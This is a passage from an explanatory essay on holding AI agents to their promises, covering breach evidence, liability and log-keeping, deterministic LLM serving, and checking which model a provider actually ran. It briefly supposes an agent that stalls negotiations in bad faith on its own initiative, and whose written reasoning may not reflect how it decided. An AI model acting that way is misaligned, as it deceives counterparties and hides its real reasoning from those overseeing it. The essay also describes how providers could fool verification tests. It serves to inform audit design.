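Running the agent again can help if the supplier says the offer was a mistake. If the agent had offered the chairs for $60, the hotel could hardly claim to have thought the supplier meant it. But an offer of $4,800 might have been an ordinary discount. Under the UN's optional article, the court would ask whether the supplier could reasonably have expected its agent to make such an offer. If tests of the same version produced a 20% discount in one run out of 30, the supplier probably could have. The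 court needs a fair sample of the agent's behaviour to decide this, but it doesn't need to reproduce the original run.

### Duties about how to decide

Judging conduct works less well when the promise is about how the agent decides. Suppose the hotel tells the supplier's agent in confidence that a wedding depends on the chairs. If the agent passes this on to a competitor, a record of its messages will show the breach, but if it only uses the information to hold out for a higher price, the price won't show that it did so.

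The most useful evidence in that case is a record of what the agent read. The supplier could have one agent talk to customers and another set prices, with software that passes on only the quantity and the date. If the records show that the remark about the wedding never reached the pricing agent, it can't have influenced the price. The supplier can then promise that the pricing agent won't see such remarks, rather than that it will ignore them, and others can check that promise against a log.

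Discrimination is harder to exclude this way, because an address or a first name can reveal what the operator has removed. But a large set of logs can reveal unequal treatment. Suppose an agent grants credit to 70% of applicants in one group and 60% in another, and the groups are otherwise alike. With 400 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about three times in 1,000. With 40 in each, it would happen about a third of the time. Under US employment law, workers can challenge a practice for its unequal effects without proving that anyone intended them, so such statistics may be enough to start a case.

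They won't show a particular applicant why the agent turned her down. To find out, an investigator would have to change the detail that reveals her group and run the agent again, as the arbitrator did in the wholesaler's case. That test works much better on a deterministic agent.

Good faith causes the most difficulty. Suppose the supplier has no chairs but its agent keeps negotiating until Thursday so that the hotel won't buy elsewhere. Each message may be polite and true. If the operator told the agent to stall, the log of its instructions will show this. If the model came up with the tactic itself, perhaps nobody at the company intended it. UNCITRAL's guide acknowledges that good faith can require an inquiry into a party's state of mind, but the model law gives judges no rule for that inquiry. The model's written reasoning may help, but it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its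 decision. A court might have to infer bad faith from a pattern, such as the agent stalling whenever the supplier was out of stock and replying promptly at other times.

### Promises about chances

The purchasing agent promised to inspect half of all deliveries. If it skips one that later poisons a restaurant's guests, the insurer can't prove a breach from that skipped inspection alone.

Once a claimant has proved a breach, courts can award damages for a lost chance. In the English case of *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a theatre manager failed to give an actress a proper opportunity to attend the final round of a contest in which 50 women competed for 12 engagements. Nobody knew whether she would have won, but she received £100. That breach was easy to prove. The insurer, by contrast, could show that inspections would have had an even chance of catching the bad delivery but be unable to prove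 that the agent had denied it that chance.

The parties can avoid this problem by writing a contract in which the agent promises to inspect every delivery that a specified public draw selects, rather than half of all deliveries. The insurer then only has to show that the draw selected the delivery and that the agent let it through uninspected.

### When damages don't help

Courts award damages after the harm, and money cannot adequately compensate for some harms. If a hospital's agent publishes a patient's records, no payment makes them secret again. A court can forbid a breach in advance, but only if someone anticipates it. When a breach could cause this kind of harm, people need good evidence that the agent will keep its promise before they rely on it, and each test run provides more evidence for a deterministic agent than for a stochastic one.

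The hospital can also take away the agent's ability to break the promise. If the agent runs on a computer with no outside connection, patients don't need to predict its choices to know that it can't email their records to a stranger. This resembles disarmament in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's sense, except that the restriction prevents a breach instead of exposing one afterwards. It doesn't help with promises that require the agent to act, such as a promise to call an ambulance.

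Damages also fail to deter an operator that can't pay them. An agent has no legal personality, so it can't owe damages itself. Its operator may be a company with little money, or someone who runs the agent under a false name. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, and a $50,000 safeguard would cut this to 1%. The safeguard prevents $100,000 of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But an operator with only $1 million to lose saves $10,000 on average and won't buy it. It would need at least $5 million at stake for the safeguard to pay for itself.

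The state could require operators to carry insurance, which would restore the incentive if insurers charged less for agents with the safeguard. For smaller promises, the parties can arrange security themselves. If the chair supplier had left $1,500 with a third party, the hotel could have recovered its full loss without finding out who owned the agent. Someone would still have to decide whether the chairs arrived on time, so deposits work best for promises whose breach is easy to see.

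### Liability and records

Supporters of judging conduct can answer much of this by making operators liable and requiring them to keep records. Operators have the logs and can improve the agents, while customers usually see only their own conversations. In Moffatt's case, Air Canada offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal assumed that evidence wouldn't have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. If courts treat missing logs the same way, operators will have a reason to keep them. Liang advises AI providers to keep incident logs and each version of their warnings and terms of service in case of litigation.

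The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, goes further. It treats software as a product and lets a court presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help the hotel recover the cost of rented chairs.

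The EU's AI Act requires businesses that use high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. An agent that orders chairs would not normally count as high-risk. Even where the requirement applies, six months may be too short, since an English claimant generally has six years to sue for breach of contract. UNCITRAL's guide lists operation logs among the information that other laws might require parties to disclose. It also warns that an operator may not have access to all the relevant information if another company supplies the system. Operators who expect disputes should secure that access in their contracts with model providers.

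Liability also lets operators decide whether determinism is worth its price. Suppose an agent breaks its promise on 50 of its 10,000 monthly orders, costing customers $300 each time. If the operator has to compensate everyone, it pays $15,000 a month. A deterministic system that prevented half the breaches would save it $7,500 a month, so the operator would spend $5,000 a month on one but not $10,000. Customers would recover their losses either way.

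This works only if customers make claims. If one in five does, the operator pays $3,000 a month, and halving the breaches saves it only $1,500. Moffatt first asked for a refund in November 2022 and did not win the dispute, over $650.88 in damages, until February 2024, by which time many customers would have given up.

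## Whether served language models can be made reproducible

What it takes to make an agent deterministic depends mostly on how its operator runs the language model. Setting the temperature to zero is easy where the interface allows it, but the same prompt can still give different answers because servers don't always do their arithmetic in the same order. Engineers have largely worked out how to prevent this, but the fixes slow the model somewhat and are mostly available only to whoever runs the server.

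### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store the numbers in a language model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008, which it rounds to 1010. Many real formats are more precise, but bfloat16, a common format for language models, keeps eight binary digits, so between 16 and 32 it can hold only multiples of one eighth.

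Horace He examined the problem in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. One example uses eight numbers that add up to exactly zero: 1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives. A computer that added them in 10,000 random orders got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero. Differences this small matter only when two tokens are nearly tied, but that can happen at many points in a long answer.

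### How other customers affect the result

Horace He multiplied the same two matrices on a graphics chip (GPU) 1,000 times and got identical results down to the last bit. His test didn't support the explanation people often give for why language models' outputs vary, which is that a GPU has many cores working at once and adds their results in order of arrival, so the total depends on which core finishes first. He explains that the operations that generate text generally don't add in order of arrival.

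The size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, varies. The software chooses a fast method for that amount of work, and different methods add numbers in different orders. He multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669, where each result was a sum of 4,096 products as large as a million each. Each method gave the same results every time it was run.

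So the server is deterministic if we count everyone's requests as its input. But each customer knows only their own, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights anyone can download, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The most common answer appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. If an arbitrator replayed a disputed message of that length on such a server, the text would probably differ from the original even if the operator had been honest.

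### Arithmetic that ignores the batch

The remedy is to make every operation batch-invariant, meaning that it adds a request's numbers in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. Only three operations in a standard language model need changing, because the others don't add up long lists of numbers.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, using the sum of their squares. In a large batch, each core can compute this sum for one token's whole list. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so ordinary software splits each list among several cores and combines their subtotals, which changes the order of addition. The batch-invariant version never splits a list, which leaves some cores idle, but small batches finish quickly anyway.

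In matrix multiplication, each core computes one rectangular tile of the result. Ordinary software splits the sums when there are too few tiles to occupy every core, and for very small batches it may switch to chip instructions that add in a different order. Horace He's batch-invariant version uses one tile size and one instruction for every batch size. It was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library.

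Attention is the hardest of the three. It combines information from all the earlier tokens in a text, so the order of its additions can also depend on how many of those tokens the server has already processed. He's version first stores the new tokens' values next to the old ones, so this no longer affects the order. When the model writes one token at a time, the cores also have too little to do unless they share the sum over earlier tokens. Ordinary software divides that sum into as many equal parts as it needs to keep the cores busy. With 1,000 earlier tokens, it might use four parts of 250 on a quiet server and two parts of 500 on a busy one. The batch-invariant version fixes the part size at 256, so it always splits those 1,000 tokens into three full parts and one of 232.

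With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, one GPU took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short responses with ordinary software. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds. A better attention routine cut this to 42 seconds, 62% longer than with ordinary software.

### Deterministic modes in 2026

vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs that many operators use to serve models, now offer an optional deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a 34% slowdown. SGLang's mode also works at temperatures above zero, which an agent needs if it samples its tokens using a committed seed.

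These modes are less complete than their names suggest. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) count a system as deterministic only if it reproduces the model's scores as well as its tokens. They varied how the server did the work and compared the next-token scores bit by bit. These are their results for vLLM with its default attention routine.

| What varied | Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary mode | Llama 3.1 8B, deterministic mode | Gemma 3 4B, ordinary mode | Gemma 3 4B, deterministic mode |
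|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other requests in the batch | 177 of 296 match | 296 of 296 | 70 of 296 | 193 of 296 |
| Pieces in which the server read the prompt | 49 of 90 | 90 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Writing a text or reading it back | 53 of 384 | 384 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
| Reuse of saved results | 3 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

The deterministic mode was perfect for Llama but barely helped Gemma in two of the four tests. SGLang's mode also failed on Gemma, and with one of its attention routines, writing and reading matched in only three of 384 comparisons for Llama. That comparison matters for audits because reading a recorded answer in one pass is much faster than writing it again. The test is very strict, though, and most mismatches in the last bits of a score wouldn't change the chosen token. Qin and colleagues don't consider every mismatch a bug. Still, an operator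 who wants to promise exact replay should test its own model and settings.

Their own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It comes with machine-checked proofs that scheduling and saved results can't change a request's scores if certain components, such as the compiler, work correctly. It generates text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode or either program's ordinary mode.

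Other engineers have tried to avoid slowing down every request. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs determinism can force a whole batch through the slower operations and cut its throughput by 56%. LLM-42 instead generates tokens with the fast, variable operations and then recomputes them in a fixed way. If a token doesn't match, it continues from the corrected one. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast operations but pads batches with dummy entries, so that every batch is the same size and is processed by the same method. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of batch-invariant software, and the gain was largest when many requests arrived at once and all of them needed determinism. An operator could therefore send the requests that involve promises to a separate server and handle the rest as usual.

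*Detent* (2026), which also aims for near-normal speed, notes that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang keep one conservative routine per operation, although a different fixed choice might be faster. Finding a faster one is slow because a single attention program has 332,464 possible configurations on one generation of Nvidia chips. Measuring just the 18,472 that suit one common setup would take almost five days.

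### Different chips and different experts

All these guarantees hold only for a fixed configuration. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of GPUs can also change a model's responses. Reasoning models are especially affected, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the chain of thought. One small reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% at temperature zero. Higher-precision arithmetic makes these differences rarer, but it is slower and doesn't rule them out. For exact replay, the operator has to keep the same type of chip and software for as long as disputes may arise.

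Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks, called experts. If two experts' scores are nearly tied, a rounding difference can send the token to a different expert, which changes the result far more than rounding alone. Some systems also limit how many tokens each expert may take from a batch, so one customer's tokens can displace another's. In *Randomness in large language models*, Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) list routing among the sources of variation that remain at temperature zero. But routing need not be a separate obstacle, since batch-invariant operations were enough to make the 1,000 answers from Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, identical.

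### Saved results and agents

An agent sends the model the whole conversation again at every step. To avoid repeating work, servers save intermediate results for text they have already processed, a technique called prefix caching. *Silent and Costly* (2026) estimates that this cuts the price of the repeated text to about a tenth and the delay by up to 80%. However, reusing saved results leaves the server fewer tokens to process at once, which can change the order in which it adds numbers.

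*Same Request, Different Answer* (Patodiya, 2026) measured how caching affects the reproducibility of agents. It used 80 tasks in which a model had to call a series of tools, with about ten requests per task. Patodiya set the temperature to zero, fixed the seed and sent one request at a time, so that neither sampling nor other customers' requests could affect the results. With caching off, all ten combinations of model and software repeated every task exactly, down to the probability of each token. Turning caching on changed the model's output in between 36% and 91% of the tasks, usually within the first few requests.

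A task counted as changed if a single token differed, and the small models solved too few tasks to show whether caching affected success. The results on school mathematics problems were clearer. Caching changed whether the answer was right in 20 of 1,300 comparisons, correcting 13 answers and making seven wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly reports that 1% to 2% of answers went from right to wrong but average accuracy changed little. These results give no reason to expect caching to make an agent break more promises overall, but it can change which customers are affected, such as who is wrongly refused a refund.

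With weights stored in 16 bits, caching changed 3.5% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to single questions and 37% of its agent tasks. Agent tasks are longer, which may explain most of the difference. If a task took ten requests and each answer had an independent 3.5% chance of changing, 30% of tasks would contain at least one change.

Storing the weights in four bits, as people often do to fit a model onto a cheaper machine, raised the share of changed tasks from 37% to 83%. Near ties were no more common, but caching changed the gap between the top two scores more, typically by 0.16 compared with 0.028 at 16 bits. When Patodiya converted the four-bit weights back to 16 bits and used the 16-bit arithmetic, the share fell to 33%. So the increase came mainly from how the software calculates with four-bit weights, not from rounding the weights.

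Caching also made repeated runs differ, because the second run started with results saved from the first. Most of the differences came from a feature of the program llama.cpp that stores whole conversations. With the feature on, 39% of tasks changed on a second run, compared with one task in 80 with it off. When Patodiya restored the saved results to the same state before each run, everything repeated exactly. The server was therefore deterministic given its state, but that state included saved results that customers could not see.

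An operator can therefore make a sequence of requests repeatable by turning off the stored conversations, which raised the average delay only from 0.29 to 0.31 seconds. Making a fresh run match one that used saved results requires either turning off caching altogether, which raised the delay to 0.87 seconds, or using operations that give the same answer with or without saved results. SGLang's deterministic mode supports caching with two of its three attention routines, but Patodiya points out that the published speed tests ran with caching off. The 34% slowdown may therefore be a poor estimate for agents, which rely on caching much more than chatbots do.

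### What customers of commercial models can achieve

A firm that rents its model can't choose which operations the server runs or clear its saved results. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two services. It sent every service 70 prompts about blood glucose meters, five times a day on two consecutive days. The models didn't reproduce their assessments, even though the repeated requests were identical to the byte and set temperature to zero and a fixed seed wherever the service accepted them.

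Using an open-weight model doesn't guarantee reproducible outputs if someone else runs it. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) had eight models label sentences from British party manifestos 100 times each at temperature zero. They used OpenRouter, a service that passes each request to one of several hosting companies. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within individual hosts rather than from switching between them. The same task was perfectly reproducible on the researchers' own hardware.

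Running a model locally doesn't always make it reproducible, however. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by agents, found that an open-weight model on a local server chose different actions in response to identical requests at temperature zero. The benchmark doesn't identify the cause, but batching and caching are plausible causes.

Providers also make results harder to reproduce when they update models without notice, and *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) warns that they may redirect requests to a different model. OpenAI has returned a "fingerprint" with each reply, a code that changes when the model or its configuration does. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) notes that customers can use it to detect a change but not to go back to the earlier version. Better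 labels would help, and *Silent Updates* (2026) proposes judging how openly providers report changes partly by whether they give each deployment a permanent identifier and keep old records available. Customers would still have to trust the host to report that identifier accurately, unless an outsider can check which model produced an output.

Coqueret and colleagues conclude that exact reproduction is generally impossible through a commercial interface, and that researchers should treat a model's outputs as draws from a distribution. They wrote for economists who use models to classify text, but a firm that rents a model for its agents is in the same position. It can save every reply, record the model's version and settings, and repeat important requests often enough to estimate how much the answers vary. It can then honestly promise a failure rate, or promise a result and pay when the agent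 fails. It shouldn't promise that anyone can regenerate a particular message.

A model's decisions may vary less than its wording. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, a model that judged the notes returned different text when requests were repeated, but gave the same verdict in all four checks. Four checks are too few to rely on, and the manifesto labels show that short verdicts vary too.

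### Recording an agent's surroundings

Even a reproducible model can give a different answer if its input changes. Suppose a refund agent looks up an order, finds that the customer received it 31 days ago and denies the refund because the limit is 30 days. If an arbitrator runs the agent again a year later, 396 days will have passed since delivery, the order may have moved to an archive and the shop may have changed the limit on its web page.

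The operator can prevent this by having the software save every request the agent makes to a tool during the original run, along with the reply. This includes every reading of the clock. During replay, the software intercepts the same requests and returns the saved replies, so the agent again finds that 31 days have passed. The requests never reach the outside world, so replaying a successful claim doesn't pay the customer twice.

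The logging system described earlier also saves the model's replies, which makes replay very cheap. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) provides every reply from its experiment, so readers can recompute all its results for free, whereas repeating the experiment with the live models would cost about $139. But to test whether the model would do the same thing again, the arbitrator has to call the model and replay only the tools.

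That kind of replay fails as soon as the model does something new. If the agent now searches for a different order number, the log contains no reply. A simulated tool could supply one, but the result then depends on how well the simulation imitates the real tool. *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of AI personal assistants, keeps an archived simulator for replaying recorded actions, but its users still need access to the model's provider to generate new ones. The arbitrator can also test the model one step at a time, giving it the recorded history up to that point and comparing only its next action with the recorded one, so that an early difference doesn't affect later comparisons.

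The software also needs a rule for matching new requests to saved ones, and a careless rule can hide what the arbitrator wants to find. *Ask WhAI* (2025), a study of simulated medical teams, matches requests by their text, model version, temperature and order, but ignores timestamps so that a replay doesn't fail just because the time has changed. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a date in a prompt can change a model's answer, and a replay that ignores dates can't reveal that. If the rule also ignores order, an agent that asks the same question five times to get varied suggestions will receive the first suggestion five times. A rule that is too strict fails for trivial reasons, such as when software lists the same settings in a different order. *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* (2025) therefore requires programs to write out prompts and settings in a consistent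 form.

Developers can also overlook an input. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a tool for analysing the choices that AI agents make in research, stored its model replies correctly but at first read some details from an outside folder, and could fail without warning if that folder was missing. The best way to find such gaps is to replay a run soon after it happens, on a machine with no outside connection. The log will also contain whatever the agent read, including customers' personal data, so operators have to protect the log for as long as they keep it.

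The remedies for each source of variation compare as follows.

| Source of variation | Remedy | Cost | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate sampling | Temperature zero, or a recorded seed | Less varied output at temperature zero, little for a seed | The provider, and customers where the interface allows |
| Other requests in the batch | Batch-invariant operations or padded batches | 34% to 62% more time in 2025 tests, less with some newer methods | Whoever runs the server |
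| Expert routing | The same operations, with no limit that depends on other customers' tokens | Included in the row above, plus spare capacity | Whoever runs the server |
| Saved results | Resetting them before each run, operations that give the same answer with or without them, or no caching | About three times the delay without caching | Whoever runs the server |
| Chips and software | Keeping the original setup | Old equipment and delayed upgrades | Whoever runs the server |
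| Model updates | Archiving the weights | Storage, and continued use of an older model | The model's owner, or anyone if the weights are open |
| Web pages, databases and clocks | Recording and replaying tool results | Storage and protection of personal data | The agent's operator |

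## Whether an outsider can check which model produced an output

A company that hosts a language model can save money by running a smaller or more heavily compressed model than the one it advertises. Its customers see only text, which may look just as good. Faults can also make a hosted model behave differently from the one advertised. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions that some companies' versions of Kimi K2 were only 61–72% similar to a reference version in how they used tools. It also cites a bug at Anthropic that stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks.

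An outsider who has the weights could check an output by rerunning the request and comparing the two texts, if both machines did their arithmetic identically. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that works this way and records the seed of every request. In 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of chip, every score and token matched to the last bit. When one machine had an older chip, the scores differed slightly. Most outsiders don't have the provider's exact chips and software, so they need a test that allows for small numerical differences but still detects a different model.

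### Drawing tokens with seeded noise

Instead of the dart throw described earlier, most modern serving software, including vLLM, uses the Gumbel-max rule, which gives the same probabilities but runs faster on GPUs. The software derives a random number from the seed for every token in the vocabulary, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the token's score. It then picks the token with the largest total:

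chosen token = the token i with the largest s_i + T × g_i,

where s_i is the token's score, T is the temperature and g_i is the noise. To get g_i, the software draws a number u between 0 and 1 and computes −ln(−ln u). Nearly nine in ten of the results fall between −1 and 3.

The rule works like giving each token an alarm clock that rings at a random moment, at an average rate of e^(s/T), and choosing the token whose clock rings first. A clock's chance of ringing first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the formula that turns scores into probabilities.

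Suppose the refund agent chooses among three actions at temperature 1, and the seed gives the following noise.

| Token | Score | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.50 | −0.19 | 2.31 |
| Escalate to a human | 1.35 | 0.95 | 2.30 |
| Ask a question | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.37 |

The agent looks up the order because that action's total is slightly higher. If the provider's chip rounds differently and computes scores of 2.49 and 1.36 for the first two actions, their totals become 2.30 and 2.31, and the agent escalates the case instead, even though both machines used the right model and seed. The gap between the two scores changes by only 0.02, less than caching typically changed such gaps in Patodiya's tests.

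The verifier feeds the recorded prompt and reply through the model in one pass and, at each position, works out which token it would have picked after the recorded text so far. A reversed near-tie between two tokens then causes one mismatch and leaves the later comparisons intact, whereas if the verifier generated the reply again, everything after the reversal might differ. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that processing a recorded reply this way handles three to five times as many tokens per second as generating it.

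### Measuring the gap

Their method, Token-DiFR (for "divergence from reference"), measures how far the provider's token fell short of winning on the verifier's machine. The score for one token is

max_i (s_i + T × g_i) − (s_c + T × g_c),

where c is the token the provider sent. If the provider sent the expected token, the score is zero. In the example, a provider that escalated the case would score 2.31 − 2.30 = 0.01, which looks like rounding. One that asked a question would score 0.94. If the sampling settings should have excluded the token altogether, the score is infinite, so the verifier caps it. The verifier then averages the scores over many tokens and flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold.

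To set the threshold, the verifier needs to know how much results differ between machines running the promised model. Karvonen and colleagues had three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, answer 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens each. They varied the type of GPU, the number of GPUs sharing the work and the serving software, and treated the resulting differences as legitimate. Then they made changes that a customer would object to, one at a time, such as compressing the weights from 16 bits to 4.

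The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. Each figure is the chance that a dishonest batch of tokens scores higher than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the provider changed | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used a different seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compressed the weights to 4 bits | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
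| Stored intermediate results in 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

Three hundred tokens is about 200 words of English, so the test can detect 4-bit compression from a short passage. It needs more text if false alarms must be rare. When Karvonen and colleagues allowed at most 1% of honest batches to fail, the figure for 4-bit compression dropped to 0.977 at 300 tokens and reached 1.000 only at 1,000 tokens.

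An honest provider and the verifier reportedly match exactly on over 98% of tokens. In the detailed data, the rate ranges from 95% to almost 100%, depending on the model and the machines. A provider with the wrong seed still matched 76–85% of tokens, because in ordinary text one token is often so likely that the noise makes no difference. The 4-bit models matched 92–93%. A single short reply therefore contains few tokens that could expose a dishonest provider, and the size of each gap adds useful information.

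Some cases remained difficult. Running Qwen3-30B-A3B on a Hugging Face software library instead produced gaps about as large as storing intermediate results in 8 bits did. Karvonen and colleagues left that library out of the honest group for this model and note that customers must decide which differences to accept. When the honest group included several types of GPU, Token-DiFR missed the temperature change and a simulated bug that chose at random between the top two candidates for 1% of tokens. It caught both within a few thousand tokens when the verifier used the same setup as the provider. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps exposed the bug even with the mixed group, using 10,000 tokens.

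A verifier can use a batch of that size to assess the provider, but not any one message in it. An arbitrator settling a dispute over a promise usually cares about a single message, and perhaps a single word. The gap at that word can still be informative. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B on matching chips, only about one token in 700 had a gap above 0.12 or fell outside the permitted tokens. If the quoted price is $150 and the gap there is 2, rounding is unlikely to explain it. An arbitrator who searched a 7,000-token contract for any gap above 0.12 would find about ten by chance, so the arbitrator should decide which words matter before running the test.

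### How a provider can fool simpler tests

Cross-entropy is a simpler measure that doesn't need the seed. For each token, the verifier takes −ln of the probability that the reference model gave it, then averages the results. A compressed model tends to choose tokens that are less likely under the reference model, which raises the average. For Qwen3-8B, the average was 0.38 in honest runs and 0.40 with 4-bit weights.

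A provider can cancel this by lowering the temperature, which makes likely tokens more frequent. At a temperature of 0.89, the 4-bit model's average fell to 0.37, so a test that flags high values would pass it. But the average Token-DiFR gap rose from 0.05 to 0.06, compared with almost zero in honest runs. Compression raises some tokens' scores and lowers others, and no single temperature can correct both. Lowering the temperature also shrinks the noise, so some tokens that should have won with the agreed seed now lose.

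Cross-entropy is still worth computing. It detected the temperature change that Token-DiFR missed in the mixed group, and a verifier who can't get the seeds has to rely on it. However, it can need five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect compression.

At temperature zero there is no noise to reproduce, so anyone with the weights can check a provider without asking for a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that hosted Llama 3.1 8B this way. Groq's results were close to the uncompressed model's, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Results from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their difference and doesn't mean their service was worse.

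Such spot checks are good at finding honest mistakes. But a provider can see the temperature of every request, so it could run the full model at temperature zero, where customers check, and a cheaper model for all other requests, including those from agents that sample.

### Distribution tests and fingerprints

Customers who have neither weights nor seeds can compare the provider's replies with those of a copy they trust. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) does this with one-token answers, using a few hundred tokens per audit. The trusted copy can be the developer's own service, in which case customers can detect a reseller substituting another model for a closed one, but not whether the developer itself has switched models. The paper also considers providers that recognise published test prompts and send them to the genuine model, which is a reason to keep the prompts secret.

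These tests check only whether replies have the right statistics overall. Karvonen and colleagues describe one that compares each reply with 100 reference replies to the same prompt. It still couldn't reliably distinguish an 8-bit model from an uncompressed one.

Activation fingerprints let a verifier check a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from its input to its scores. With Activation-DiFR, the provider multiplies each token's list of activations by a random matrix, which shortens the list to a few numbers but roughly preserves the distances between lists. The provider sends the result with the reply, and the verifier does the same calculation and compares the results. Because activations differ even where the chosen tokens agree, Activation-DiFR needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression as reliably as Token-DiFR did with 300.

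Fingerprints don't need a shared seed, but they can't show that the model chose the text. An operator could change "Friday" to "Monday" in an agent's message, run the edited message through the correct model and send valid fingerprints. This could help the operator escape a promise, but it wouldn't save computation, since the operator still has to run the correct model.

### Cryptographic proofs

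A proof of inference can help customers who distrust the developer of a closed model, which the methods that use a reference copy can't do. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, much like the hash of a sealed number, and attaches to each reply a proof that the committed model computed it. The customer can check the proof without having the weights, and if the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about them.

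Proofs used to be far too slow. The 2024 system zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a 4,096-token sequence through Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof covers every token, where the reply stops and, if the model samples, the draw from a seed the customer contributed to.

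Sable proves an exact calculation, so it replaces floating-point numbers with integers, and the provider has to serve that integer version. The integer version's most likely token matched the ordinary model's at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. However, the integer versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Sable's proofs are large, at 135 megabytes for 4,096 tokens. They also aren't zero-knowledge, so for now the system suits open-weight models.

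Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which hides the model's weights. According to Solberg, it has proved outputs of Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, with proofs of about 19 megabytes. By default, each proof covers only one token, the one most likely to follow a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard. However, FlashProve doesn't check sampling, and a reply that the provider cut short would pass as complete. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to read the same text.

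FlashProve-Next lets the provider keep its usual floating-point model and sampling method. The provider commits to the weights, the hidden instructions and the sampling rule. After each reply, it proves that a random selection of the calculations and token choices was correct, allowing for rounding. A proof for a small model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

Checking only a selection can miss changes that matter for promises. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the cost more than sixfold. Song aims to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model, and explicitly excludes small changes to the output, which would include a changed delivery date.

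Other systems also save time by proving less. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only randomly chosen layers of the model and includes a run on a 70-billion-parameter model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all intermediate values and reveals only those on certain paths through the network. For a 7-billion-parameter model, committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds to produce a proof.

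Trusted hardware avoids most of this overhead. Some recent Nvidia GPUs can run a model in a protected mode and sign a statement of which software they ran, with an overhead of about 20%. Customers then have to trust the chip maker's keys and the chip's resistance to tampering, and providers that use other companies' chips may not have this option.

### Auditing a few requests

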